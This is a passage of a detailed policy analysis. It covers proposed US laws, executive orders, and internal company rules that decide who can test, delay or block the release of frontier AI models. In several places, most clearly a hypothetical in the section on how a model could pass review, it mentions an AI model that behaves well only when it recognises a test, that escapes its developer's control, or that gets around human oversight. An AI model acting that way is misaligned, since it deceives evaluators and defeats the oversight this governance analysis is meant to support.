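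These developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to publish a review of it. They would also have to name the corporate officer primarily accountable for their safety framework, but Anthropic does not propose giving that officer power over releases.

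Anthropic offers lawmakers a range of options for enforcement. In its main design, a government agency could act when it identified any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that a model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite its safeguards.

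The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could also restrict models already on the market.

Anthropic suggests several protections against abuse of this power. Lawmakers could require the agency to sue for a remedy instead of imposing it directly, with fast-tracked cases or temporary restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent. They could also allow the agency to act only in response to one of the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. Developers could challenge any remedy through expedited judicial review.

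This design is weaker than the airplane safety rules that Anthropic's chief executive compared it to when promoting it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that frontier models should be tested and audited as airplanes are, and that the government should block or reverse a release that does not meet high safety standards. But the framework does not clearly require an outside evaluation before each launch. Its ordinary remedy is to hold up the company's next model, while the one that caused concern stays on sale except in extreme cases.

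### Bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act comes closer to giving the government power to block a model's release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before initial release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to complete its review, with a possible 30-day extension.

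The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, which gives them far more force than CAISI's would have under OpenAI's blueprint. However, the developer could deploy the model if the government did not finish its review in time, so a slow review could delay a model by at most about two months.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA has cleared staff and classified knowledge of how adversaries attack. Its review would cover serious cyber threats and a model's help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but not the possibility of a model escaping its developer's control.

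The FRONTIER Act is closer in approach to the White House accord. The AI Kill Switch Act applies later, when a dangerous system is already running and needs to be shut down. A shutdown order can work if the model runs only on its developer's servers, but it would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download. It could therefore supplement a review before release but not replace one.

The table compares the executive order with the three proposals that set out a review in the most detail.

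| | Executive Order 14409 | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | NSA director finds strong cyber capabilities | Public release of one of the most capable models | 10^25 operations, plus a revenue or spending test | Release of a covered model, or deployment after a substantial change |
| Tester | Federal government | CAISI | The developer and an independent evaluator | NSA |
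| Deadline | Up to 30 days | Set by Congress; the model may go ahead if CAISI misses it | None before release; risk reports at least every six months | 30 days, perhaps 30 more; the model may go ahead if the government misses it |
| Power to block | None | None | Yes, for four listed violations | Yes, through the NSA's recommendations |
| Appeal | Nothing to appeal, since the developer decides | Nothing to appeal, since the developer decides | Expedited judicial review | Presumably the ordinary courts |
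| Internal deployment | Outside the 30-day review | Periodic assessments, with no power to stop it | Risk reports cover substantially riskier internal models | Depends on how the rules define deployment |

All four are weakest on internal deployment. Lawfare objects that focusing on public deployment misses some of the most serious future risks, which may come from models that companies use internally. An unreleased model can also leak to an adversary or be misused by staff. For these reasons, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Axios that the government should assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. She also expected companies to press reviewers hard to rush any test that held up the launch of a finished model.

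A quarterly assessment would reduce that pressure because no launch would depend on it. But by itself, it would let a company release a model between assessments. To cover both risks, a government would need regular access and a separate power over releases.

### The essays of 30 November

By November, Amodei had extended his proposals to cover what happens inside a company. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he set out five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

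Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a plan that would require companies to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block training as well as deployment. Developers would also have to admit embedded evaluators and meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

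Under the fourth and newest principle, Amodei would have Congress make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. The wait is meant to stop models from improving one another faster than people can check them. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. Because the law would also bind its rivals, Anthropic could accept a longer delay without falling behind them.

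Hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The essay calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it.

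They proposed that limits should rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross each limit. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, the metric that OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a week earlier.

According to Diario TI, the main difference between the essays is that Amodei would leave the decision to the law, while Altman and Brockman would leave it to an agreement between developers. The OpenAI essay gives governments no specific role. It also doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to verify compliance, or describe what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. In June, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI. The November essay still treats this as a question for society but names no public body to decide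 it.

Some critics think even Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. They therefore disagree about whether testing could ever make superintelligence acceptable, and if it could not, licensing would only determine who builds it and when.

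### How a model could pass under two designs

Suppose a large developer finishes a model that is no better at hacking than earlier models and refuses to help with weapons. The developer's engineers suspect that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, but there is no accepted method for finding out whether they are right.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer submits the model to CAISI on 1 March. If Congress has set a 45-day deadline, CAISI has until 15 April to test it. CAISI finishes its cyber and biological tests within a month, but two other companies have submitted models in the same week, and on 15 April its staff are still devising a test for deception. The deadline passes and the developer releases the model. If CAISI had finished on time and recommended against release, the developer could still have released the model after publishing the recommendation and its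 own response.

Under Anthropic's framework, a late evaluation would not clear the model, because failing to complete a required evaluation is itself a violation. But the model could still get through if no adequate test method exists. For example, the developer could publish its own results and release the model in March. In June, an independent evaluator with plenty of time and full access could then report that the known tests revealed no significant risk and that no better tests exist.

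None of the four violations has occurred. If lawmakers have also barred the agency from acting on its own assessment, it can't respond to the engineers' suspicion. The outcome depends on how the evaluator treats missing evidence, and would be different if the evaluator concluded that the uncertainty was itself a significant risk.

Khan suggests giving the government a limited extension when it misses a review deadline, instead of clearing the model automatically, since otherwise the rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest. The American AI Security Act includes a 30-day extension, but it still clears the model if the review isn't finished by then. Making the developer wait until the review is done would prevent this, but it would also let officials block any model by never starting its review, and an agency with too few staff would block models unintentionally.

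### What regulators know and how fast rules age

A government can use blocking power well only if it can tell which models are dangerous. In his June essay, Amodei acknowledges the argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs. This information gap is large in AI because most of the relevant experts work at the companies. Officials who misread a test could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

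However, the government knows things that companies do not. OpenAI points to the government's classified intelligence and its expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear defence. Khan adds that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could plausibly assess all of them itself. She says a bipartisan House draft bill, the Great American AI Act, implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, which is ten times the budget the Associated Press reported. Experienced testers would probably come from the companies they would then test, and might hope to return, so Khan recommends rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

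This objection is a good reason to fund the testers and use outside evaluators. It is a weaker reason to deny the government any power to act on their findings, because an official needs much less expertise to act on a clear warning than to produce one.

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have barred developers from releasing models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train if the models posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to be able to shut these models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous and that a law focused on the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure but contains no such ban.

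Amodei gives a similar explanation for Anthropic's earlier caution. In 2023 and 2024 the company could foresee that models would become dangerous but not exactly how, so it feared that a detailed law would impose useless paperwork and miss the real risks. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, especially after Mythos showed what a model could do to cybersecurity.

The usual remedy is to let an agency update the rules. Anthropic proposes an annual review of which developers the law covers, and perhaps a switch from computing power to capabilities as the threshold. But an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the companies that understand them best. Khan recommends public consultation and a published reason for each change, which would slow the agency down but make it harder for one company to get a standard changed in private.

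### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. On this view, a leading company asks for rules that are expensive to follow because it can afford them and its smaller rivals can't. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the government to have the power to block models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposal would bring more such accusations.

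People who want more regulation have similar suspicions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while its chief executive, Amodei, proposed how fast everyone should go. Sacks treats Anthropic's interest as a reason to resist the rules, while Karpf thinks regulation can change how companies behave and concludes that someone other than Amodei should have the power to set the rules.

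Anthropic's thresholds address part of the complaint. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford an evaluator, and smaller companies would be exempt. But a successful start-up would become subject to all the requirements at once when it crossed the threshold, which Khan compares to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. A leading company could also gain more from shaping the tests than it spent on taking them. If CAISI developed its measures of self-improvement with the developers, as OpenAI proposes, those companies would help define which models count as dangerous.

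Officials might also use the power for their own purposes. According to TheZvi, Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation, said the precedent set by the White House's refusal over Mythos worried him more than the immediate harm. Lawfare notes that the government and Anthropic had clashed repeatedly over personalities, and suggests that passing an informal review with no known standards may depend at least as much on good relations with officials as on safety.

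A president who disliked a company could delay its model for weeks on national security grounds, which matters when rivals are a few months apart. Judges might eventually overrule the decision, but they are often reluctant to question national security claims, and the company may be unable to see the classified test its model failed.

The best reply is that the government has already used this power informally, without a list of permitted grounds or a clear way for the company to challenge the decision in court. A statute could limit the power to a few defined risks, require officials to treat equally capable models alike, and give the company a quick hearing. These limits would not prevent every abuse, but they would give a company legal grounds to contest a refusal, leaving it better off than Anthropic was over Mythos.

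### Competition with China

The Trump administration's main objection is that regulation would make the United States lose its lead in AI. In the opening of the order that created the voluntary review, the White House attributes that lead partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Lawfare reports that even some supporters of regulation worry that licensing would hurt American companies competing with China. If the government blocked an American model, customers might turn to a Chinese one with weaker safeguards.

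How much a government review would reduce the American lead over Chinese models depends on whether it delays training or release. Amodei puts that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months. A 60-day review, the longest the American AI Security Act allows, would equal a sixth to a third of it. But a company can keep training its next model while it waits for permission to release the last one, so the review would reduce its sales more than it would slow its technical progress.

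Amodei's waiting period would slow developers more, because it would delay the use of new models in research, and the delay of 60 to 90 days would accumulate with each generation. He would offset this by slowing China down, and he supports three bills that would tighten export controls on advanced chips and related technology. Strict security rules would also help, since a lead is of little use if a rival can steal the model weights.

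### Tests that do not yet work

The most basic problem with blocking models over loss of control is that nobody has a reliable test for it. The power to block models that fail a test has little value until a meaningful test exists. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, or to measure how close AI is to improving itself. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop the methods later.

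A government that relied on a poor test could block mostly safe models and still let dangerous ones through. Suppose that 5 models in every 100 are dangerous, and that a test catches 60 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 20 per cent of the safe ones. If officials blocked every flagged model, they would stop 3 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and would let the other 2 dangerous models through.

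Those 19 mistakes might be acceptable if each meant a month's delay and each dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, but they would be very hard to defend if each meant a permanent ban. An unreliable test can therefore justify a closer look or a short delay more easily than a final refusal.

Legislators also have to decide whether the government must show that a model is dangerous or the developer must show that it is safe. If the tests are weak, the first rule will let almost every model through, while the second could stop almost every model. Anthropic's framework mostly follows the first rule, since a finding of danger triggers the agency's power. Amodei's November thresholds lean towards the second, because a developer would have to reach a standard before continuing.

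Other duties do not depend on a good test. A company can report that a model has broken into someone else's network without being able to explain why it did so. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that voluntary reports have been insufficient and wants mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious cases, and more information about models in internal use. These measures would help officials respond to warning signs while researchers work on better tests, though often only after something had gone wrong.

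### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can set a ceiling, which bars states from imposing stricter rules on the same subject, or a floor, which every company must meet but which lets states require more.

OpenAI wants federal law to set a ceiling on state regulation of frontier safety, through what it calls "reverse federalism". Congress would adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws, add a federal evaluation, and then displace state laws that regulate the same risks. States could still legislate on other subjects, such as child protection. OpenAI argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead on testing because no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access.

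The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, also prefers a national standard to differing state laws. A developer releases the same model everywhere, so a single set of definitions and deadlines would save it money. The strictest state can also end up setting the rules for the whole country, including for people who did not elect its legislators.

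The Trump administration has pursued preemption too. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) links the June order to a December 2025 order on preempting state AI laws. An executive order generally can't displace a state statute by itself, so the administration needs either an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

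Anthropic's proposal comes much closer to a floor. It argues that Congress should preempt no state laws unless it passes a law at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Even then, preemption should cover only specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk and closely related reports. Complying with federal law would not make companies immune from state lawsuits. TheZvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also treated his November principles as a floor and opposed broad preemption.

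Anthropic's condition could still let Congress weaken a state rule. Its framework gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York will give them 72 hours. Congress could meet Anthropic's standard with a 15-day rule and then displace New York's stricter rule as a closely related reporting duty. States would be better protected if Congress had to match the strictest state law on each subject it took over.

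Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws in a day, whereas CAISI may need years to develop the tests meant to replace them. Until the tests were ready, developers would be subject to neither. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal system was working. It would also need to define "the same frontier safety risks" precisely, or courts could spend years distinguishing frontier safety from ordinary consumer protection.

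### Prospects in the new Congress

In late November 2026 the American AI Security Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and members were revising the FRONTIER Act. All pending bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will then control both chambers of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation had largely stalled while Republicans followed Trump's opposition to regulation, and that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill. According to the Business Times, the election and growing public concern have made a safety law more likely.

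Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Trump can veto any that Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators if all of them vote. A law letting the government block a model would therefore need substantial Republican support. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill shows that some exists, but the president disclaimed mandatory licensing only six months ago.

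The chip export bills that Amodei supports have a quicker route, because lawmakers are negotiating to add them to defence legislation that must pass before the end of 2026. Among the safety measures, incident reporting may have the best chance, because OpenAI and Anthropic both support it and it appears in the bipartisan Great American AI Act draft. Even incident reporting could take time to put into practice. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but Khan found in June 2026 that officials had still not settled which incidents count.

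## Who makes the release decision inside each company

No American official has statutory power to block a model, so a company's own rules determine who can stop a release. At most frontier developers, the chief executive or executives who report to the chief executive decide. Safety staff assess the model and recommend what to do. The board of directors can overrule the executives, but only if it learns of a problem in time and wants to act.

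The table compares the written rules at six companies. For Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, it uses the safety frameworks they published in 2025.

| | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and preparedness staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | The board; its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Covered, but review by the advisory group is optional |
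| Anthropic | Safety and research staff | The same staff, in written reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together (2025 policy); since February 2026 the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve some decisions | The board, most of whose members the Trust elects | Partly covered, since the policy also applies to training |
| Google DeepMind | Model and safety teams | The same teams, in a safety case | One or more internal councils | Senior executives and Alphabet's board | Covered for large deployments of models that could speed up AI research |
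| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines | "A leadership team" | Mark Zuckerberg and the board | Limits on staff access to high-risk models |
| Microsoft | Evaluation teams | Staff who write a deployment recommendation | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Chief executive and the board | No separate decision |
| xAI | A "risk owner" for each danger | Not specified | Not specified | Elon Musk and SpaceX's board | Not specified |

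When a Google DeepMind model reaches a critical capability level, staff must write a safety case, and a governance body must find it adequate before general release. That body might be the AGI Safety Council, which the co-founder Shane Legg has led, or the Responsibility and Safety Council, which the chief operating officer has co-chaired. Senior managers run both councils, so a council's approval is a decision by management rather than an outside check.

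At Microsoft, the executives responsible for the AI governance programme make the decision. Staff must first persuade them that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The company's president and chief technology officer have jointly led its Responsible AI Council, and the chief technology officer also helps build the technology, so the decision may not rest solely with people whose job is safety.

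At Meta, the leadership team can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes, so a safety officer he overruled would have no effective appeal. xAI assigned responsibility for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control but did not identify who approves a launch. It now belongs to SpaceX, whose stock market listing concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

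Newer documents may fill some of the gaps in the last column, because SB 53 now requires large developers to describe how they review extensive internal use.

### What a board can delegate and take back

Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, places a company's business under the direction of its board unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors meet only occasionally and can't review every product, so they delegate most decisions to the chief executive, who delegates some of them further. The board can also give many of its powers to a committee of directors.

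A board that delegates a power can usually take it back. Suppose a board resolves that the company may not release any model without the safety officer's approval, and the officer then refuses a launch. The chief executive has no authority to override the refusal, but the board can meet the next day, cancel its resolution and approve the launch itself.

A rule in the charter would last longer, because changing a charter normally takes a shareholder vote as well as the board's approval. Directors have some reason to avoid such a rule, because Delaware judges have traditionally been wary of boards that give up their discretion over major questions in advance. The legislature relaxed part of that doctrine in 2024.

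Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary company mainly serve its shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people the company materially affects and with a public purpose named in its charter. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

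This form protects directors who delay a profitable model, but it rarely forces them to delay one. Courts will generally accept the balance struck by informed and disinterested directors, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance, so a person harmed by a model could not sue the board for breaching this duty.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

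At OpenAI, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both, judges how much risk remains and advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

An appendix to the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines "OpenAI Leadership" as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes the final launch decision, accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf, and appoints the members of the advisory group. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out that OpenAI did not name the group's members when it published the framework.

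If OpenAI's advisory group advises against a launch, the chief executive can still go ahead without breaking the company's procedure. The chief executive also judges whether the company has reduced the risk of a "High" capability model enough to release it.

Overruling the advisory group would probably not break California law either. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its *Frontier Governance Framework*, under which the company must write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, drawing on the group's recommendations "as available and appropriate". The details of who decides are in the *Preparedness Framework* appendix instead.

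The advisers have a smaller role in internal deployment. In its November 2026 statement, OpenAI described a safety review before each stage of a model's life cycle, including internal use, but said only that the resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to internal models "in some cases", and then only to the risk that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI could therefore use an unreleased model internally for months without the group considering it.

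OpenAI may change these arrangements. In August 2026 it was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Whether OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release

OpenAI's board has had formal power over launches since 18 December 2023, when the company adopted the first version of its safety framework. Under that version, the company's leadership made decisions by default, and the board could reverse them. OpenAI adopted the framework a month after the board removed and then reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive.

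OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise the full board. Altman sat on it, so he helped oversee decisions he had made as chief executive. He left that September, when the committee became an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Its other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman.

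OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The wording left it unclear whether the committee could act without the board. The update was a company announcement, so OpenAI could have replaced it with another.

OpenAI wanted to restructure its business so that it could raise capital more easily. Because a nonprofit controlled the company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, spent a year reviewing the plan. In October 2025, they agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments from OpenAI, including one that safety and security decisions must come before financial considerations.

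Accounts differ on whether, after the agreements, the committee can veto a release or only advise delaying it. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, wrote that the committee can halt a release. Kolter told him that it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and that the agreements largely confirmed the powers it already had.

The terms that Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, published that month make clear that the committee has a veto. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter's milder wording may describe how the committee prefers to work, since a body that can order a halt will often get what it wants by asking. Even a delay could continue indefinitely if it lasts until the committee is satisfied.

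The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. If the company ignored an order to halt, the Foundation could replace the company's directors. The agreements also make the committee's power harder to revoke than an ordinary delegation, because OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance. A board that wanted to weaken the committee would therefore have to explain the change to a public official who could object.

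The public does not know whether the committee has ever used this power. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether it had stopped or changed a release, saying its proceedings were confidential. The committee also depends on the company for much of its information. Under the 2024 arrangement, company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, but it also meets people from the safety and security teams. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the committee's influence would depend partly on whether it could hire its own staff.

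OpenAI's safety committee is only partly independent of the company. In November 2025, the three members other than Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter does not, but he can attend the board's meetings and see the safety information its directors receive. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on model evaluation for the US government. Like Kolter, he observes the company's board without a vote.

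Christiano has kept his post as a senior adviser at CAISI while joining OpenAI's committee. He will stay out of CAISI's work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations, so the government loses his help in evaluating other developers' models too.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the Trust

Anthropic's policy gives one safety official a larger formal role in releases than any OpenAI employee has. In its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to maintain the position of Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff sent reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to this officer and the chief executive, who made the decision. Both had to approve, so each effectively had a veto.

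Two of Anthropic's seven co-founders have served as its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish and, from October 2024, Jared Kaplan, who was also the chief science officer. A co-founder can refuse the chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee can. But Kaplan was responsible for both the research and judging whether its products were safe, and each co-founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the company listed in November 2026.

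The 2025 policy also made the officer responsible for receiving anonymous reports of violations by the company. An employee who thought the officer had wrongly approved a model would have had reason to hesitate before reporting it. Anthropic widened the reporting channels in February 2026 and let employees ask informally about a possible violation before reporting it.

The board oversees the two executives, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share, Class T, that lets it elect and remove most of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and who have no financial interest in the company.

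Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not run the company, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. Suppose the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a launch for Friday, but the trustees think the model is unsafe. The trustees could ask the four directors they elect to call a meeting. Those four could outvote the other three and instruct the chief executive to wait. If the four disagreed with the trustees, the Trust would have to replace them first, and the model might be public by then.

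The Trust has more direct power when Anthropic decides to go ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The board and the Trust must both approve such a decision, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The Trust can therefore withhold approval when competition is most likely to lower standards, since this marginal risk argument depends on what rivals have already released.

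Since April 2026 the Trust has also been entitled to regular briefings. It can request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, and Anthropic needs its approval for the reviewers it selects, so the Trust has a way to check what executives tell it. These powers come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can amend after consulting the Trust. The Trust's right to elect directors is in the charter and is much harder to remove.

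### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, but new investors who wanted faster releases could not replace the board to get them. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the ordinary Class A shares together carry 49.9 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1 per cent. It belongs to Founder LLC, a company in which each continuing co-founder has one vote.

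The founders' share also affects the balance of power between them and the Trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the Trust appoints four of the seven directors and the founders effectively control the other three seats. But the seven founders can dissolve the Trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees' control in a fight over whether to delay a model.

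Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reached the same conclusion from the company's registration statement. He added that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees might be good at spotting a conflict of interest but still defer to the executives on whether a model is dangerous.

The requirement that all seven founders agree gives the Trust some protection, because any one of them can save it by refusing. As long as the Responsible Scaling Officer is a co-founder, the officer has this veto in addition to the authority of the job, which is all an outside hire would have.

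The listing also changed employees' interests. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, and non-founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day. Employees already held shares before the listing, but those shares had no daily market price. Now a decision to delay a model can visibly reduce employees' wealth, and their votes might decide the Trust's future.

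The listing also made it easier to sue the board for neglecting its public purpose. Shareholders in an unlisted Delaware public benefit corporation need at least 2 per cent of the shares to bring such a case, which would be worth $20 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. In a listed one, $2 million worth is enough. An investor could use this right if they thought the board was ignoring safety or neglecting profits, but either case would be hard to win because courts defer to directors.

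Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, as the White House accord requires. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Neither is an Anthropic executive. But the Trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it doesn't need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

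Once most of the founders have left and their special share has disappeared, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor could not replace them all at once. The Trust would then have the most power on the board, with no founders' majority to oppose it.

So far the founders and the Trust seem to have wanted the same thing. Stavros Gadinis of the University of California, Berkeley told NPR that their agreement helped Anthropic hold back its Mythos model for several months. He also said the company felt it was leading at the time. There has not yet been a public dispute in which the trustees wanted to delay a release while the founders, trailing a rival, wanted to go ahead.

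On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. The written policy is weaker, because the directors could comply with it and still break Amodei's promise if a rival caught up.

### Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the safety officer

A safety officer's formal power is weaker if the person they refuse can replace them. At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman has a large part in choosing the safety leadership. He personally announced Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic, as Head of Preparedness and called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

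OpenAI reorganised its safety leadership in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety, left the company, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that the safety department moved under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

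Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the merger, arguing that it would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. This is a benefit because a flaw is easier to fix before a model is finished. But the head of safety now reports to an executive who is also responsible for research. To keep risk monitoring separate from research, as the European code of practice requires, OpenAI could give the monitoring role to someone else, such as the Head of Preparedness.

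Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer works alongside the chief executive but is an employee. The board could remove the officer, and the Trust could influence that decision through the directors it elects. At Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, the safety leads are executives or staff within the ordinary management structure, so their superiors can reassign or dismiss them.

All six companies pay their own safety officers, usually partly in shares, so an officer who delays a valuable product may lose money. None of the 2025 frameworks requires the chief executive to get the board's consent before dismissing the officer. Whistleblower laws may protect an officer who reports a danger, but the company can often find another reason to reorganise the officer's department.

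OpenAI's committee members and Anthropic's trustees are better protected because they are not employees and the chief executive cannot dismiss them. But they know less about any particular model than the staff who tested it, and they act only when someone brings them a problem.

### From advice to final decision

OpenAI's Head of Preparedness and head of safety have advisory authority over releases. Either may persuade the Safety Advisory Group, but the chief executive can reject its recommendations. Meta's leadership team can likewise reject what its reviewers recommend. xAI's risk owners have at most advisory authority, because the company's 2025 framework makes them responsible for reducing a risk but doesn't define a role for them in the launch decision.

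At Google DeepMind, a council can withhold the approval a model needs, which gives it something close to a veto. An individual safety officer on the council has only a say in its decision. Microsoft's governance executives have more formal authority, since they can approve a release as well as refuse one. But they report to the chief executive, who could overrule them, so in a serious disagreement they could do little more than delay the launch.

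Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had the strongest position of any individual safety officer. The officer could veto a release, and the chief executive could not override that veto alone. The officer did not have final authority, however, because a release also needed the chief executive's approval and the board could rewrite the policy.

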